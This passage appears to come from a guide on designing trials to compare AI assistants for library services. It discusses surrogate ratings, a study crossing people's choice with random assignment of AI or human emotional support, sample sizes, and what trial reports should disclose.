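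The experts generally agreed that a surrogate works only for changes of the same kind as those it was tested on. A new kind of model could therefore break a link between ratings and outcomes that had held for years. Suppose that in earlier trials, each extra 5 rating points went with a benefit of 0.04 SD, because people liked assistants that got things right. A company then trains a model on ratings, and the model gains 10 points by being warmer. Based on the earlier trials, the expected benefit would be an extra 0.08 SD, but the warmth may have done nothing for the outcome. Training a model to raise a measure is one of the easiest ways to break the measure's link to the outcome, even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anybody.

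Assistants raise two further difficulties. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that researchers have often used surrogates, early measurements that stand in for long-term outcomes, to study short treatments such as a training course, but people keep using assistants after the early measurement. Companies also update their models, so a six-month trial may end with a different assistant from the one it started with. Whenever an assistant gains memory, a voice or a new training method, an evaluator should run a new trial to confirm the earlier link between ratings and outcomes before relying on it.

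### Giving people what they didn't choose

An ordinary trial doesn't measure whether people wanted the assistant they got, which matters in a library. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) crossed people's choices with random assignment in two experiments. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to talk about it with an AI or with another participant, who was a stranger. About two thirds chose the AI. A computer then assigned them a partner regardless of their choice and told them which kind they had, and they talked by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. After exclusions, 944 people remained, with between 157 and 358 in each combination of choice and partner.

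Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it found the conversation more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than those who got a person did. Among people who had chosen a person, those who got the AI were somewhat more satisfied, but the AI had no general advantage. Averaging the results without regard to choice would have shown an advantage for AI that fitted neither group. People who wanted a human listener also did not measurably benefit from getting one, at least when the listener was a stranger.

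The researchers had another AI model score how empathetic the AI's replies were, and found no difference between the replies to people who had chosen the AI and those who hadn't. The two groups therefore seem to have judged similar replies differently. This doesn't prove that *getting* one's choice improves the experience, because the people who chose the AI already differed from the others. For example, they expected a human stranger to be much more judgmental. The researchers also excluded about 23% of participants in the human condition and 11% in the AI condition, mostly for technical trouble or too few messages. They report that including everyone who had talked with their assigned partner barely changed the results.

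Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. The shift appeared regardless of what people had chosen at first. In a separate study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share who said they would choose AI for personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while among those assigned to impersonal topics it hardly changed. The analysis included only these 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers also recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to.

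If people come to prefer whichever assistant they are used to, a library that installs A and surveys its visitors a year later will find that they prefer A, and would have found that they preferred B if it had installed B. The five-assistant trial therefore compares the share of each group who kept their assistant. Everyone had the same time to get used to one, so a difference between 66% and 47% is evidence of a difference between the assistants themselves.

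### Crossing choice with several assistants

The library services could adapt Shi and colleagues' design by letting each visitor try three assistants, with names hidden, on a task of her own and pick a favourite. The computer would then give a third of visitors their favourite and the others an assistant chosen at random. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) warns that participants' stated preferences may differ from their true ones. Here a visitor has reason to answer honestly, because her answer may decide which assistant she uses for three months.

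The people assigned at random might produce the following invented benefits, in SD.

| Favourite | Share of visitors | Given A | Given B | Given C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| B | 30% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| C | 20% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

A is the most popular, but the people who prefer it would do better with B. Those who prefer B or C are right about what suits them. If the library installs B for everyone, the average benefit is about 0.12 SD, compared with about 0.10 if each person gets their favourite. The best policy is to give C to the people who prefer it and B to everyone else, which raises the average to about 0.14. Visitors' preferences are therefore useful evidence, even though the popular vote picks the worst of the three assistants.

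The visitors who were allowed to choose their assistant show whether choosing has an effect of its own. Someone who chose her assistant may put more effort into learning it. *Taking a chance* (Walter, Blaha and Esserman, 2023) compares designs for separating three effects. The *treatment effect* is the difference the assistants make. The *selection effect* is how people who would pick A differ from people who would pick B, whichever they receive. The *preference effect* is how the result depends on whether people receive the assistant they would pick. An ordinary randomised trial shows only the treatment effect, but one that also lets a random group choose can estimate all three without bias.

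Letting some people choose also makes the trial more attractive. If a third of visitors choose and the rest are randomly assigned one of three assistants, about 56% get their favourite, compared with a third when everyone is assigned at random. According to Walter and colleagues, patients who receive the treatment they prefer are less likely to withdraw. Some visitors will have no favourite, and the librarians should let them say so and assign them at random.

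The main drawback of this design is the number of people it needs. Shi and colleagues planned for 64 people in each combination of preference and assignment, which is enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. To detect the 0.10 SD by which C beats B among people who prefer C, the library services would need about 1,570 in each combination. Since only a fifth of visitors prefer C, the three randomly assigned groups would have to total about 23,500 people, or 12,000 with a good baseline measure. Five assistants would make 25 combinations. A smaller trial should therefore use this design with only two assistants, the favourite and its most promising rival.

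People may also use an assistant they weren't assigned. A library visitor assigned C might use A on her phone, and with several candidates it becomes hard to tell which assistants her results compare. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) proposes asking for people's preferences and restricting which options they can end up with. The library can restrict which assistants are available on its own computers, but it will have to ask visitors which ones they use on their phones.

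### When ratings, choices and outcomes disagree

Before the trial, the librarians should decide which outcome comes first and how large a difference would matter. Suppose they settle on 0.05 SD.

| What the trial finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Outcomes clearly favour one assistant and ratings another | Follow the outcomes, after checking that they cover what visitors wanted help with |
| Any difference in outcomes is too small to matter | Follow later ratings and free choices |
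| Outcomes are too uncertain to tell | Choose provisionally and keep measuring |
| First and later ratings disagree | Follow the later ones, counting people who gave up |
| Ratings and free choices disagree | Ask visitors why before following either |
| The best assistant on average clearly harms one group | Offer that group another, or apply the rule for combining welfare chosen in advance |
| Users benefit but other people lose | Apply the panel's decision about whose interests count |

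The second and third rows are easy to confuse. If B's advantage over A is 0.01 SD with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.04, the assistants are about equally good for the main outcome, and visitors may as well have the one they like. If the estimate is the same but the range runs from −0.20 to 0.22, the trial hasn't shown that the assistants are equal, and A could be doing considerable harm. The library might then randomly assign half its branches to each assistant and compare them again after six months.

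The first row needs the most care, because the librarians would be overruling what people say they like. If Desmond has seen the results and still wants A because it makes his mornings cheerful, the library can keep A available to him while making B the default. It has less reason to keep A available when A's users lose money or health through mistakes they can't see, or when someone else bears the losses.

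### What a report of the trial should disclose

Someone judging another evaluator's trial should be able to find:

- the exact version and settings of each assistant, and the date of any update during the trial
- who paid for the trial and supplied the assistants
- whom the evaluators invited, how many took part, and how many dropped out of each group
- the main outcome, the smallest difference that mattered and the rule for choosing, each with proof that the evaluators fixed it in advance
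- every rating, choice and outcome for every assistant, with ranges and with the size of each subgroup
- the regret from choosing by each measure, and how the evaluators kept luck from inflating it
- which results come from a surrogate, and which long trial tested it on similar assistants
- any departure from the plan

The last item is the easiest to leave out. During one of their experiments, Shi and colleagues forgot to reset a counter in their survey software, which sent a batch of 50 people to the AI condition. The researchers recruited 34 more people for the human condition and discarded 34 of the 50 at random. They described all of this in the paper, so readers can judge whether the mistake matters. Readers could not have spotted it from the final numbers alone.
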